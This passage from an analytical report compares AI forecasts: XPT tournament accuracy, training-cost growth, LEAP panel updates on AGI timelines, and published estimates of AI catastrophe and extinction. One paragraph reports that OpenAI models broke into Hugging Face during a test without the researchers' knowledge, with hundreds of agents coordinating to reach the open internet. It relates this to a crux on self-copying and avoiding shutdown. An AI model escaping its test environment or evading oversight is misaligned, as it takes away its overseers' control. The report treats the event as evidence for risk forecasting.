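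The 38 questions included other measures of AI progress, and a full calculation would use every resolved AI question, not just the four surprises that FRI highlights. The experts also gave each of those four results a probability below 50%.

Even a ratio of 65 would apply only to the pace of AI progress, but the groups disagreed mainly about whether capable AI would kill people. By the earlier calculation from the postmortem survey, adopting the experts' timeline would have raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 only from 0.225% to 0.29%. A superforecaster who was wrong about AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that armed forces will keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

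### The cost of training runs

The forecasts of spending on AI were also too low. For the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the median of experts from all fields was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Hadshar found it striking that the XPT forecasts had proved inaccurate so soon, since participants made them after Cotra's forecast and for an earlier date.

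Teams with low forecasts argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting their spending. If the cost of the largest training run doubled every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters' forecasts imply, it would reach about $300 million in 2050 (calculated). In Epoch's model, spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, so from $60 million in 2023 it would pass $300 million between 2025 and 2029 (calculated).

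The experts were closer on the level of spending but hardly better on its growth. Their forecasts imply growth of 6% to 20% a year, well below Epoch's lowest rate.

### Early tests favour forecasts of fast progress

A defender of the superforecasters could reply that 2025 was too soon for a fair comparison. An early AI win can disprove a forecast that AI will not win an Olympiad gold before 2035, but a forecast that it will win by 2030 cannot be disproved until 2030 is over. Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, so it could count among the resolved questions in 2025 only because AI had already won.

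If AI had not won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the superforecasters would have deserved a little more credit than the experts. They had given that outcome a probability of 97.7% and the experts 91.4%, a ratio of 1.07 in the superforecasters' favour (calculated). Small credits like this add up over many questions, and a count that omits them is biased towards people who expect fast progress.

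This argument is weaker for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, because those questions had fixed dates and slow progress would have counted too. The ratios for these three, leaving out the Olympiad, multiply to 17, but the combined ratio would be much lower if the three results share a cause.

Some forecasts of fast progress have already failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. The best score started at 72% and ended the year near 80%, while some forecasters had expected it to end near 90%. Epoch's reviewer doubted that faulty test problems were to blame. However, OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of the whole test (calculated). These faults may have held scores down, so the forecasters may have been less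 wrong about AI than the result suggests.

### The questions for 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the five domain experts gave 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, it will be only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour (calculated).

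No such statement from Bostrom had been found by early October 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. However, the XPT question depends on Bostrom's opinion, not a developer's.

The question on "advanced AI" also appears to be unresolved. One of the four required abilities is learning *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Developers have little commercial reason to test a language model on an Atari game from the 1980s, so the question could stay unresolved even after a system has all four abilities. The median AI expert gave only a 5% chance that a system would qualify before 2029.

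The 2030 questions on AI catastrophe and extinction will probably provide almost no evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, the likelihood ratio will be 1.003 in the superforecasters' favor (calculated).

None of the most informative cruxes from FRI's adversarial collaboration has clearly resolved either. The event closest to the METR crux came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of AI agents at 700, and METR described how hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet. The break-in is alarming, but it does not show that models can also plan how to copy themselves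 and avoid being switched off, as the crux requires.

Another crux is whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate will reach 5%. Checking this would require surveying the same people again. FRI asks a newer panel similar questions, but that panel's answers are not a substitute.

### Newer forecasts of AGI

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. They joined to forecast AI in general, not to take part in a tournament about extinction.

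FRI asked the panel about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

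These years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. On the same condition, the experts also put a 75% chance on AGI arriving by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates puts their overall probability at 50% in about 2057 (calculated).

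That is close to the XPT, where the AI experts' Bostrom forecasts reached 50% in about 2055, so the experts' view appears to have hardly changed. The superforecasters' view has changed much more. In 2022, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047 (calculated). The comparison is rough because the two panels have different members and LEAP's AGI is probably harder to achieve than a system that would satisfy Bostrom. But a harder definition should lead to later dates, so it would not explain why the superforecasters' date is earlier.

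LEAP provides better evidence that forecasters have changed their minds, because FRI has asked the same people one question twice. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

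In a later survey, superforecasters now expect faster near-term progress than experts on one measure. METR measures how long a software task would take a skilled person and how often AI systems complete tasks of that length. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and before it closed METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

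In 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel gave a median date of 2039 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Sentinel assumed that no catastrophe would happen first and that neither governments nor companies would slow development.

### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a LEAP survey taken between 19 May and 10 June 2026, contains the closest successor to the XPT's question on AI catastrophe. The new question has the same three deadlines and nearly the same threshold, which is the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The main difference is that experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at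 cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are similar to those of the XPT's superforecasters when they assume slow progress, and to those of its AI experts when they assume rapid progress. Even assuming rapid progress, they gave 10% for 2100, slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without any assumption about progress. The most likely reason is that the samples differ, which would fit the suspicion that the XPT attracted AI experts who were more worried than most of their profession, though LEAP is not a random sample either.

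Forecasters also expect the danger sooner if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the LEAP medians imply a catastrophe risk of 0.22% a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, 0.21% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.11% a year after that (calculated). The XPT experts' forecasts implied only 0.043% a year before 2031.

FRI says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is about 12. This effect is consistent with the finding that timelines explain little of the gap between the XPT's groups, because those groups had fairly similar timelines.

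The two scenarios can't be combined into a single forecast without the probability of each. An earlier LEAP survey asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. FRI first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after readers objected. If a panelist is 60% sure that progress will be slow and expects everyone to recognise it, the predicted share could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%, depending on whether the panelist gives an average or the most likely result.

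Some panelists doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

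The panel considered smaller disasters quite likely. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters can be more pessimistic than experts about AI accidents. But an XPT catastrophe requires about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 in this question (calculated).

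### Estimates that count other events

Most other recent estimates differ from the XPT's in the outcome they cover, the deadline, or both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Samotsvety (2024) quotes a Metaculus forecast. The notes to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, list estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted an estimate in September 2026.

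| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus, quoted in 2024 | AI kills 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
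| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years | 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Only the Metaculus figure is directly comparable with the XPT, and its 5% lies between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12%.

The Delphi result, which looks the most frightening of the group forecasts, has a much lower threshold than the XPT's. A million deaths are about 1/800 of the XPT's threshold, and a financial loss can count even if nobody dies. The Delphi figures are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such outcome by 2030 would be 85%, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion (both percentages are calculated for this report). Part of the difference may arise because the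 18 risks overlap and some of them, such as unemployment, could do their damage gradually instead of in one event. Part probably comes from asking about 24 risks one at a time, since people tend to give each item on a long list more weight than it would get within a single total.

The 2023 survey's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, so its 5% could refer to a future in which everyone survives. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to attendees of an event on AI existential risk at Harvard. Before it began, their average answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average.

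Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, like the XPT's, but over a much shorter period. A 10% chance in ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly 20 times the highest yearly extinction risk that the XPT experts' medians imply (calculated). According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considered the risk from current models low. The summary above the L.A. Times article attributes the 10% to "this decade", which would end in 2030 instead of 2036. The mistake probably comes from a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. He wrote, without giving a percentage, that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

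The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Marcus Williams's forecast has the earliest deadline, about September 2029. If humanity survives until then without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, that will count heavily against his 70% forecast. But the forecast no longer applies if either happens, and in September 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's pace, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development.
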